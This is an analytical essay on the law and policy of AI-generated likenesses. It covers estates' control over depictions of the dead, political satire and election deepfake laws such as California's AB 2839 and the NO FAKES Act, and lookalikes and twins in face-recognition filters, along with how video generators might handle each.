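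In the rooftop clip, Cruise and Pitt wear plain dark clothes. To claim copyright infringement, a studio would have to show that the clip copied something from a film, but the actors' complaint is that it uses their faces. An agreement limited to copyright could therefore fail to cover the clip that started the dispute. The actors have ByteDance's earlier promise about likeness, but SAG-AFTRA is not a party to the agreement, and a single actor has much less power to enforce a promise than all the major studios together.

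### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

OpenAI's Sora app required living people to opt in before anyone could depict them, but it let users depict dead celebrities unless someone objected. Within three weeks of the app's launch in September 2025, users had made fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police, Michigan Public reported. Another showed him wrestling Malcolm X, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

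Zelda Williams, daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, objected to strangers "puppeteering" the dead. On 7 October, Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice agreed and asked people to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025), OpenAI replied that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to block depictions of those figures. OpenAI did not define "recently". Robin Williams had died 11 years earlier and King 57 years earlier, so a ten-year limit would have excluded both from this protection.

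On 16 October, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced that Sora would block depictions of King while the company strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. The new statement said that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control", and invited requests from estates without specifying that the person had "recently" died. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (Munshi, 2025) reported that users could still depict other dead figures. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would decide who counted as a public or historical figure.

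An opt-out leaves most of the work to the family. According to The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora*, an agency executive called attempts to opt out of Sora "slow and cumbersome", and there was no formal process at the time. The law review article *Forgiveness Before Permission* objects that estates have to search the internet for misuse that OpenAI could have prevented.

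### Family control and historical depiction

The dead can't consent to being depicted or answer a fake as a living president can, and American law generally doesn't let anyone sue for defaming them. Their relatives often know best what they would have accepted, and can be badly hurt by the videos themselves. Ilyasah Shabazz was two when her father, Malcolm X, was assassinated, and 60 years later strangers were generating joke videos of him. These are good reasons to give close relatives a say in how the dead are depicted, whether or not the likeness has commercial value.

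But King is also part of United States history, and his heirs' interests can conflict with telling it. For the film *Selma* (2014), the director Ava DuVernay rewrote King's speeches because his estate had already licensed the film rights to the originals to another project. The obstacle was copyright in his words, and an actor could still play him without the estate's permission. If every generator let estates block a likeness completely, heirs could block critical documentaries as easily as cruel jokes, and a film-maker who relied on generated scenes would have less freedom than DuVernay had.

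Bernice King answered the free speech argument by saying that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness." This is doubtful as a description of American law. Munshi notes that the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false, and foolish speech is protected too. But the First Amendment limits the government, not OpenAI, which was free to refuse the videos because they were cruel. Her objection is much stronger as an argument about how a company should behave.

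Blocking King completely also prevents videos that his family might welcome. A teacher might ask for a silent scene of King marching from Selma to Montgomery in 1965, a real event. A clip of him giving an invented speech is riskier, even if the words are admirable, because viewers could mistake it for a real recording. A generator could allow the march with a permanent label, refuse the robbery, and require the estate's permission before creating new speech for him. This would take more judgement than blocking his face, and the filter would make some mistakes, but it would preserve much of the historical value that OpenAI said it wanted to protect.

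The family's say should also weaken with time, because King's children remember him but nobody alive knew Abraham Lincoln. A limit of 70 years after death, the longest the proposed NO FAKES Act would allow, would protect King until 2038 and would no longer cover Lincoln.

### People without an estate

Deepfake expert Henry Ajder pointed out that many dead people have no well-known or well-funded estate to represent them, according to Hoodline (2025). A murdered teenager's parents may have no legal document that makes them her "authorized representatives", and a man who died without close relatives has nobody to make the request. A generator that acts only on requests from estates will therefore protect people who already had the most protection.

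An estate's decisions may not reflect the wishes of the whole family. In 2014 Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate, which his two sons controlled, sued his daughter Bernice for his Nobel medal and his Bible. If the sons had licensed a generated video of King for an advertisement and she had objected, her objection would not have counted under a rule that recognises only the estate's owners.

When a dead person has no formal estate, a generator could accept an objection from any spouse, parent, child or sibling who can prove the relationship, much as YouTube accepts privacy complaints from close relatives of the dead. One objection should block strangers from depicting the person, because the service can lift the block if the family changes its mind. It should not block other close relatives, or a dead man's estranged brother could prevent his widow from animating her wedding photograph for the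 funeral. This rule would not settle whether she may post the video if the brother objects.

When nobody is left to object on a dead person's behalf, the service has to decide for itself what to refuse. It could at least apply the rules it uses for living people whose consent it can't check, which would rule out sexual videos and invented speech. A user could still animate a portrait of an unknown soldier from 1916, as long as he didn't speak.

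## Satire and political speech

OpenAI cited free speech interests when it let users depict dead celebrities. Those interests are strongest when a clip mocks a living politician. Satire uses humour, irony or exaggeration to criticise people or institutions. Parody imitates a recognisable style, such as that of a campaign advertisement, for comic effect, and a clip can be both.

Satire and parody differ from deception in what the maker wants viewers to believe. A satirist who shows a governor riding a giant goose through the state legislature expects viewers to know it never happened, while a fraudster needs them to think his clip is real. Satire can still cause harm if viewers miss the joke or someone else passes the clip off as a genuine recording.

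### The preacher and the fake advertisement

In 1983 the magazine *Hustler* printed a parody of Campari advertisements in which celebrities talked about their "first time" drinking the liqueur. In the parody, the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine told readers in small print not to take it seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the parody as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

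In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Jerry Falwell's award for the emotional distress a parody advertisement had caused him. It held that public figures can't recover damages for such distress unless the parody contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Falwell had argued that the advertisement was too outrageous to deserve protection, but the Court replied that outrageousness depends on jurors' tastes and that political cartoons are often meant to hurt their subjects' feelings.

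The actual malice rule protects generated video less than it might seem to. Someone who generates a clip of a governor taking a bribe knows that he didn't take it, so the maker's knowledge is rarely in doubt. The maker's defence depends almost entirely on whether a reasonable viewer would take the clip as fact. *Hustler* could rely on the absurdity of its text, but a realistic video of Falwell staggering down a hotel corridor would have been much harder to defend. The ruling also concerned a public figure, so it would not necessarily protect the man who posted a video of his colleague sobbing.

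### The transformative use test

Falwell's claim was about distress, and California's Supreme Court devised a separate test for right of publicity claims in *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup had sold prints and T-shirts with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether a celebrity's likeness was raw material for a new work or the "very sum and substance" of the work. It ruled against Saderup because he had drawn the Stooges skilfully but added nothing significant of his own. The court contrasted his drawing with Andy Warhol's portraits, which it thought could be read as a comment on celebrity.

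Two federal appeals courts applied the transformative use test to video games in 2013. Former college quarterbacks Ryan Hart and Sam Keller sued Electronic Arts over football games whose players matched real athletes in details such as height, build and shirt number. Both courts ruled for the athletes by two votes to one, because the digital players did what the real ones were known for, in the same setting. Users' ability to change the players' appearance did not alter the result. In an earlier case, a California court had found that a game's exact copies of the members of No Doubt were not transformative because they were still performing as a band, even though the game let them do so in outer space.

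In the goose clip, the generator copied the governor's face exactly, which counts against the maker, as it did against Saderup and Electronic Arts. But the joke comes from the scene, which shows the governor riding a goose rather than doing what he is known for, so a court would probably find the clip transformative. It might decide differently if the governor gave one of his usual speeches on the Moon, since the No Doubt ruling suggests that a strange background isn't enough.

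The test works worst for deadpan satire, in which the governor stands at his usual lectern and calmly announces something ridiculous. The clip changes neither his face nor his setting. He might have no publicity claim anyway if nobody used the clip to sell anything. But the test was designed to separate creative work from merchandise and doesn't consider whether viewers are deceived, so a generator can't use it to identify dangerous political clips.

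### Kohls and California's election laws

Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", had roughly 80,000 followers on X and 360,000 subscribers on YouTube, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024). In July 2024 he posted a video, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it on X. That September, Kohls sued minutes after Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

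The first law, AB 2839, applied to people who shared election material that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. It covered fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and some fakes of election officials and voting equipment. Satirists could post such material only with a disclaimer in a prescribed format. Anyone who received the material could sue.

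In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law provisionally in October 2024 and ruled against it permanently on 29 August 2025. He objected that the law punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not equally false ones that helped. Because the law singled out speech by content and viewpoint, California had to show that it served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

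Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, and mentioned robocalls, purportedly from Joe Biden, that urged New Hampshire voters to stay at home. But he thought California could have written a narrower law, for instance one limited to false statements about when, where or how to vote, or one that allowed only candidates who had been harmed to sue. He also suggested fact-checking, including the notes that X's users attach to misleading posts. California's expert replied that political deepfakes spread too quickly for the government to counter. This objection is strongest for a fake posted the night before an election, when a correction may reach voters too late.

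Bloomberg Government's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that Mendez also rejected the disclaimer because he thought it would "kill the joke". The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says the prescribed text was too large to fit on Kohls's videos. Mendez also found the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether the Harris video broke it.

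The second law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez struck it down under Section 230 without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. Legal Newsline reports that his ruling covered only X and the video site Rumble. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says California had agreed not to enforce AB 2655.

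California appealed in September 2025 and asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to reinstate AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The challengers filed their answer in March, and the appeal appears to still be pending.

### Minnesota's law and X

Minnesota makes it a crime to knowingly distribute deceptive synthetic media in the 90 days before an election with intent to influence voters, according to AI for Lawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*. The law is still in force because its challengers have so far lost on procedural grounds.

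Kohls challenged Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes together with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. A district judge found that Kohls lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the case to sue, because he had labelled his videos as parody and they therefore probably fell outside the law. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to block the law while the case continues. It noted that Franson had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

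X Corp. also sued, arguing that the law violates the Constitution and conflicts with Section 230. In July 2025 the court put the constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit ruled in the other case (Internet Cases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). That December the court refused to rule in X's favour on Section 230. According to FindLaw, the judge saw no evidence that the law had injured X, and thought the company unlikely to act with the reckless disregard that could make it liable.

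X then amended its complaint. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has asked the judge to dismiss the new version too, arguing that X still hasn't shown a credible threat of prosecution. None of these rulings decides whether Minnesota may punish realistic political satire, so a satirist who omits the label, perhaps because it would spoil the joke, still can't be sure a clip is legal there.

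### Cruz, Blackburn and the text of the bill

When the attempt to pass the federal NO FAKES Act failed on 17 November 2026, Senator Cruz said the bill could create liability for legitimate satire and cited videos in the Los Angeles mayoral race. Senator Blackburn answered that the bill exempts satire and that a counter-notice leads to court review.

Blackburn is right that the bill has an exemption. The U.S. Senate text exempts a replica "used consistent with the public interest in bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire ...". But the bill does not define "bona fide", and the phrase "consistent with the public interest" is ambiguous. It could mean that the public has an interest in satire generally, so any sincere satire qualifies, or that a court can weigh the value of each joke. Cruz's fear is much more plausible on the second reading.

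The exemption for satire matters because the bill's definition of a replica doesn't depend on whether anyone is fooled. A photorealistic clip of a governor riding a goose is "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable", so it is a replica even though nobody would believe it, and labelling it as AI-generated is no defence. The exemption for documentaries is lost if a clip creates a false impression that it is authentic, but the one for satire has no such condition, so it could cover deadpan clips that some viewers believe.

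Blackburn's second point is mostly wrong. A counter-notice goes to the platform, not to a court. Under the bill, the platform restores the clip only if it "opts to", although Donaldson writes that it does so if nobody sues within 14 days. If the person depicted doesn't sue and the platform does nothing, no judge considers the joke. The satirist could sue over a dishonest notice, but would have to pay for that separate lawsuit.

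The timetable is especially bad for election satire. If a candidate has a clip removed ten days before the vote and its maker files a counter-notice the next day, the platform can't restore the clip until five days after the election without risking its legal protection. If the candidate sues in the meantime, the platform has to keep the clip down.

Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that three senators besides Cruz raised concerns when the committee approved the bill in June: Republicans Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt and Democrat Alex Padilla. NetChoice, a technology trade group, called the counter-notice system "unworkable". In *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation described the bill as "another layer of internet censorship". YouTube and TikTok support the bill, which suggests that large platforms can accept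 its duties. But a platform that wrongly removes a clip mainly harms the satirist.

Congress could fix much of this while keeping the new right. It could specify that satire qualifies regardless of its merit, require platforms to restore a clip when nobody sues, and shorten the waiting period before an election.

### Why the prompt can't settle it

Suppose a comedian generates a clip of a governor at a lectern, announcing that he has moved Tuesday's election to Thursday because he plays golf on Tuesdays. The comedian posts it to followers who know his work, and they laugh. Two weeks later, on the night before the election, a stranger cuts the line about golf and posts the rest in a neighbourhood group with the caption "Please share", and some people stay at home on Tuesday as a result.

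The same frames amused the comedian's followers and misled those voters. The caption, audience and edit came after the generator had delivered the clip, so no one could have identified them from the prompt. Asking users about their purpose doesn't help much, because a fraudster can also claim to be making satire.

The generator can detect that the governor is giving a false election date, the kind of falsehood that Mendez thought a narrower law might cover. Refusing all clips with false voting instructions would also block the golf joke, but the comedian could easily have the governor cancel something else. The rule would restrict satire only slightly and prevent one of the worst uses of a fake politician.

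### Four ways to handle satire

A generator could respond to political satire in four simple ways. The table shows how each would treat three clips.

| Response | Governor on a goose | Governor moving the election | Colleague sobbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all real people who haven't consented | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Allow with a permanent label | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Allow only visible exaggeration | Allows | Refuses | Refuses, unless the scene is absurd |
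| Allow officials but not private people | Allows | Allows | Refuses |

Refusing to depict any real person without their consent is the simplest rule to apply, and it protects private people without requiring software to recognise satire. Satirists could still write, draw and hire impersonators. But a governor could consent to flattering videos of himself while his critics could not generate mocking ones, which is close to the one-sidedness Mendez found in AB 2839. A company may lawfully choose this rule, but if every major video generator had it, politicians would control most of the synthetic video about themselves.

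A permanent label works well for a clip like Kohls's, whose maker is happy to admit that it is fake. A small mark in the corner is also less likely to ruin the joke than the disclaimer California prescribed. Labels fail worst on the edited election clip, since whoever cuts the golf line can often crop out the label too. A label also doesn't help the colleague, whose coworkers may enjoy the video even though they know it is fake.

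Visible exaggeration is harder to remove than a label because it is part of the whole picture. Someone who reposts the goose clip without its caption will fool almost nobody. A rule requiring visible exaggeration also fits the reasoning in *Falwell*, where the libel claim failed because the advertisement was so absurd. But the rule would ban deadpan satire, which can be the sharpest kind because it stays close to what politicians really say. A filter that looked only at the pictures would probably also have refused Kohls's video, because the exaggeration was in the narration.

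Allowing depictions of officials but not of private people would protect the satire that matters most to public debate. Voters could still mock their governor, but the generator would refuse to depict a user's colleague. However, a believable fake of an official can also do the most damage, for example by showing a governor announcing a new election date. The generator would also have to identify officials. It could recognise a governor, but not most town councillors, and a user could falsely claim that a neighbour holds office.

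A combination seems better than any of the four alone. A generator could allow absurd clips of officials and candidates, label the deadpan ones, and refuse clips that give false voting instructions or depict unverified private people. Some deadpan clips would still lose their labels and deceive people, but preventing that entirely would mean refusing much legitimate criticism.

### Who may require a refusal

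The First Amendment doesn't restrain companies, so they can choose among these rules, just as OpenAI could block depictions of King. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court also indicated that a platform's choices about what to carry can be protected speech (discussed in Masnick, *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey*, 2026). A law ordering Google to generate jokes about a governor might therefore violate Google's rights. But *Moody* concerned social media, and courts could treat a generator's refusals differently.

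A state that required Google to refuse the jokes would be in a much weaker legal position than Google would be if it chose to refuse them itself, because the state would be restricting political speech. Its law would probably have to pass the same test that AB 2839 failed.

States have a better case for requiring generators to refuse intimate images, as MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) explains when it compares Minnesota's ban on nudification technology with California's election laws. But xAI persuaded a federal appeals court on 2 October to halt the ban while its lawsuit continues (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

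Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, describes the ban as a strict-liability law and expects the case to help settle what state of mind an AI company must have to be liable. Under strict liability, a company can be punished for a forbidden image even if it took care to prevent such images. A cautious company would refuse anything close to what the law forbids, perhaps including a caricature of a president as the naked emperor from the fairy tale. A law that punished only companies that knew of the problem or ignored it would leave more room for such pictures.

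Officials can also pressure companies without passing a law. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. The senators who publicly urged ByteDance to shut down Seedance probably did not violate this rule, but a governor would violate it by threatening to cancel a company's state contracts unless the company blocked jokes about him from its video generator.

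## Lookalikes

A lookalike is a real or generated person who resembles someone else closely enough to be mistaken for them. For example, a satirist whose video generator refuses to depict a governor can still hire an impersonator. If the impersonator uploads his own photograph, a face search may match him to the governor and lead the generator to refuse him too, even though he agreed to the use of his face.

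### Four kinds of resemblance

| Case | Example | Does it depict anyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting lookalike | A man who looks like Tom Cruise makes a video of himself cooking | No, unless the video presents him as Cruise |
| Chance resemblance | A film-maker asks for an invented detective, who turns out to look like a nurse | No, unless the model copied the nurse's face from its training data |
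| Steered resemblance | A mattress shop adjusts an invented man until he looks like a particular actor | Yes |
| Identical twin | A woman makes an avatar of herself that looks just like her sister | No, unless the video presents her as her sister |

Resemblance alone is a poor test, because it would let Cruise stop another man from filming himself and let either twin veto the other's avatar. For invented faces, the maker's intent is a better test. The mattress shop chose its face because it looked like the actor, while the film-maker had never heard of the nurse. Once she complains about the resemblance, though, leaving a degrading scene online is a deliberate choice.

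Viewers' beliefs matter most when the face belongs to a real lookalike. The man in the kitchen wrongs Cruise only if he lets people think Cruise is in the video or approved it. Viewers' beliefs are a poor test for the mattress advertisement, because by that test the shop could add a label and keep using the actor's face to sell mattresses.

### Hiring a double

In 1983 the fashion company Christian Dior advertised its clothes with a picture of an imaginary wedding. Three real celebrities were among the guests, and a secretary named Barbara Reynolds stood behind them. An agency had supplied Reynolds because she looked like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. Onassis, who never endorsed commercial products, sued under sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law. Reynolds protested that nobody could stop her from using her own face.

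In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), Judge Edward Greenfield of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, ruled for Onassis. He held that the law's words "portrait or picture" cover a deliberate close resemblance, and that the overall impression matters more than small differences between two faces. The lookalike, Reynolds, created that impression with the help of her makeup, her hairstyle and the real celebrities around her. Greenfield would not let an advertiser "disclaim the very impression he sought to create". Reynolds could still use her resemblance at parties, on television and in plays, but could not pose as Onassis in advertisements.

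The same agency supplied Phil Boroff, who resembled Woody Allen, to the video rental chain National Video. In its advertisement, he leaned on a shop counter beside cassettes of two of Allen's films. Judge Constance Baker Motley of the federal court in Manhattan found the case harder than one about a drawing, which exists only to represent its subject, because Boroff had a right to his own face. In *Allen v. National Video, Inc.* (1985), she wrote that Boroff's photograph would be a portrait of Allen only if most people who could recognise a real photograph of Allen were likely to think it showed him. She wasn't sure enough of that to decide the point without a jury. She ruled for Allen under the Lanham Act instead, because consumers were likely to think he had endorsed the chain or was involved with it.

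One version of the advertisement carried a disclaimer in tiny print that an agency had provided a "celebrity double". Motley found this inadequate because most readers would miss it, and those who noticed it could still think that Allen had approved. A disclaimer would have to be bolder and make clear that he did not endorse the chain. An "AI-generated" label has the same weakness, since viewers still can't tell from it whether the star agreed to the advertisement. Boroff could keep working as a lookalike wherever the context made it completely clear that Allen was not involved. Allen won again over another lookalike advertisement, also under the Lanham Act, in *Allen v. Men's World Outlet, Inc* (1988).

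### A borrowed voice and a robot

Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler's manager whether she would take part in a commercial, and he refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture, and the agency had a licence for the song.

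In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), the Ninth Circuit found that Bette Midler's voice was enough to identify her. Its rule covers only the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The Supreme Court later let Midler collect $400,000 from Ford's advertising agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992).

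Samsung advertised video recorders with a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery, posed beside the *Wheel of Fortune* game board. The ad's joke was that the show would still be running in 2012. Vanna White, the show's host, sued. In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit majority agreed that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's statute. But they held that the state's common-law right protects a person's identity however an advertiser evokes it, and that the costume, pose and set together pointed to White.

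Nobody could have mistaken the robot for White, so its appearance worked like a prominent disclaimer. The majority still thought a jury could find that viewers were likely to believe she had endorsed the recorders, partly because Samsung had paid the other celebrities in the series. A jury awarded her $403,000 in 1994, according to *J385*, a University of Oregon course page on communication law.

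When the court refused to rehear the case, Judge Alex Kozinski (1993) dissented. He argued that only the game board made people think of White, so a monkey in a wig would have evoked her just as well. In his view, the majority had given every famous person a right over "anything that reminds the viewer of her", with no exception for parody. He also worried about advertisers who remind viewers of someone by accident, such as by using a character who resembles a local newsreader in Reno.

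Kozinski's objection is especially strong when the rule is applied to generators. A face search would not match the robot picture to anyone, and a filter for everything that might remind viewers of someone would refuse many invented game-show hosts. The advertiser knows whom it meant to evoke, so it makes more sense to hold the advertiser responsible than to rely on the generator to infer that intent.

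### How often strangers look like twins

*Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (Sami, Soleymani and colleagues, 2022) used the average match score between identical twins as the threshold for a potential lookalike. With the face recognition network FaceNet, that average was about 0.69. Of roughly 239 million comparisons between photographs of unrelated people, 792 (about 1 in 300,000) reached the threshold, with scores up to 0.76.

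At that rate, an invented face would have about a 3 per cent chance of resembling someone in a gallery of 10,000 people as closely as an average twin. In a country of 340 million, it would resemble about 1,100 people that closely. These figures are only a rough guide. Sami and colleagues warn that their collections are too small to predict how common lookalikes are in the general population, and the results depend heavily on the software. On a smaller collection, a commercial program scored 16,274 pairs of strangers as more alike than its average pair of twins, while FaceNet did so for 97. But some resemblance to a living person seems almost unavoidable, so a rule that invented faces must resemble nobody would be impossible to follow.

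A resemblance that looks accidental may also come from the training data. The T-shirt prompt that made Stable Diffusion reproduce a real person did not specify anyone in particular. In 2021 Ryan Webster and colleagues showed that some supposedly invented faces from an earlier type of image generator closely resembled people in its training photographs. If the nurse suspects this happened to her, the developer can search its training data for her picture, but she usually can't.

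Twins are far harder for the software than strangers. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, a NIST report, set thresholds that wrongly matched 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people of the same sex. At those thresholds, five of the most accurate algorithms gave these results:

| Pair | Share wrongly matched |
|---|---|
| Identical twins | 99.5% to 99.6% |
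| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78% to 85% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 3% to 16% |

About 0.7 per cent of Americans are identical twins, so a service with 10 million American users might have 70,000 of them. Hanaoka and colleagues found that algorithms which did well on ordinary mugshots were no better than others at telling same-sex twins apart. Twins' similarity scores fall with age as their faces diverge, but they usually stay above the threshold for a match.

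Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, tested current face recognition software on 21,120 pairs of photographs from 80 sets of celebrity twins. Half the pairs showed one person twice and half showed both twins, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The software was right just over 76 per cent of the time. In 43 of the 80 sets, a mole, freckle or other skin mark could distinguish the twins, but the software did not use such marks. It works from images only 112 pixels wide, in which a freckle may be hard to see.

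### Why no threshold separates them

Suppose a service wants to allow people who happen to look like an actor but block invented faces that someone has deliberately made to resemble him. It scores each face on its similarity to his photograph. Suppose the lookalikes' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.50, and the invented faces' scores follow one with an average of 0.60. Both curves have a standard deviation of 0.10, so they overlap heavily.

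| Block at or above | Lookalikes wrongly blocked | Near copies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 69% | 7% |
| 0.55 | 31% | 31% |
| 0.65 | 7% | 69% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 93% |

To catch 99 per cent of the near copies, the service would have to block 91 per cent of the lookalikes. Better software could separate the two groups' scores further, but some lookalikes may still score higher than the copies. Photographs of twins score almost as high as two photographs of one person, and a generated face can look less like its subject as the head turns.

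Even perfect software might be unable to tell whether a video of a twin is authorised, because a woman's authorised video of herself and a stranger's unauthorised video of her twin sister could contain exactly the same frames. The videos would differ only in how they were made.

### People and software disagree

People may not see a resemblance between two faces that software gives a high match score. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, compared how 177 people and ten neural networks rated 20 difficult pairs of photographs. On the 13 pairs that showed one person twice, pairs that people rated as more alike also tended to get higher scores from the networks, with an average correlation of 0.27. On the 7 pairs that showed different people, the correlation was −0.19, meaning that pairs people rated as less alike tended to get slightly higher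 scores from the networks.

Seven pairs are too few to establish how general this is. But Sami and colleagues found something similar when they trained a separate network to measure how alike two faces look. Some pairs of strangers got high match scores from the commercial program but didn't meet the new network's standard for twins. A generator's filter could therefore refuse a man people wouldn't mistake for the actor, while allowing an invented face that fans would recognise as him.

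People are not clearly better than machines at telling twins apart. Zang and colleagues review one experiment in which 25 volunteers with unlimited time judged frontal photographs correctly 93 per cent of the time, often relying on moles, scars and freckles. But in another study they review, *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, a neural network beat nearly all of 87 students when some of the photographs showed faces from the side.

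### Sky and Tilly Norwood

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that spoke in a voice called Sky. Many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI assistant in the film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her" that day. Johansson said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration.

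OpenAI withdrew Sky within days. It said the voice was another actress's natural speaking voice, and that it had cast her before approaching Johansson. *The Washington Post* saw documents that supported this, and the actress said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her.

NPR asked a laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98 per cent of them, but about a dozen were at least as close. Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored higher than she did.

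If OpenAI's account is accurate, Johansson would have had trouble meeting the test in *Midler*, because nobody told the actress to imitate her. Altman's post is better evidence for her. Even if OpenAI chose the voice innocently, it could have used the resemblance to promote the product, much as National Video used props to make people think of Allen. The actress behind Sky was a consenting lookalike, and when OpenAI withdrew the voice, she could no longer be heard in the product. David Greene's dispute with Google over the synthetic host "Charlie" raises the same difficulty, because Google says it based that voice on a paid actor.

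In 2025, the production company Particle6 introduced Tilly Norwood, a generated actress who had appeared in a comedy sketch. Briony Monroe, a Scottish actress, believed the company had used her face and mannerisms, and the union Equity supported her. Particle6 said it had created the character from scratch. Both sides could be sincere, because a model trained on many faces can produce a resemblance that its user didn't ask for. The company's prompts and reference images might settle the dispute, which can't be done by comparing pictures of Monroe and Norwood.

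### Appeals, records and reviewers

A man who looks like Tom Cruise needs a way to appeal when a filter blocks him. He could pass a liveness check and show an identity document, which would be good evidence that he is a real person and not Cruise. But the service should not then exempt his account from all matches to Cruise. If the software can't tell the two men apart, that exemption would also let through photographs of Cruise.

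A safer approach is to generate his videos only from the recording he made during the check. ByteDance's arrangement accepts later pictures if they match the verified face, so one twin could verify herself and then submit pictures of her sister. The service would also have to stop the man from advertising mattresses as Cruise. It could adopt Motley's condition that the context make clear who he is.

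When the face is invented, the best evidence of intent is usually the record of how the user made it. Earlier prompts, rejected versions and uploaded photographs may show that the user was trying to copy the actor. Similar evidence counted against the advertisers in court. The agency had told Hedwig to sound like Midler, and the defendants in the Samsung case called their ad the "Vanna White" ad. But these records also contain innocent users' private drafts, so a service should delete them after a fixed period and open them only when someone complains. A person who runs an open-weight model does not have to keep these records.

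Human reviewers can weigh this evidence, but comparing faces well takes time. In the proficiency test that Towler and colleagues report, people without special skill had an AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing. Forensic examiners reached 0.91 and took about 26 minutes per pair, so 1,000 appeals would take them about 435 hours. Combining the ratings of human experts and software raised the AUC to between 0.92 and 0.99. A service could reserve that effort for cases where the identity check and the records leave real doubt.

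A close-up photograph might help a reviewer tell twins apart by a mole. Skin marks are less useful for judging a generated face, because the generator may have removed or invented them.

The nurse is harder to help, because the film-maker's records will contain nothing about her. If the detective appears only in a short clip, the film-maker can give the character another face at little cost. Changing a finished film would cost much more, and without evidence of copying, it is hard to say that he owes her the change. If the clip is sexual, the service should remove it whatever the records show, because people who know the nurse may believe she is the woman on the screen.
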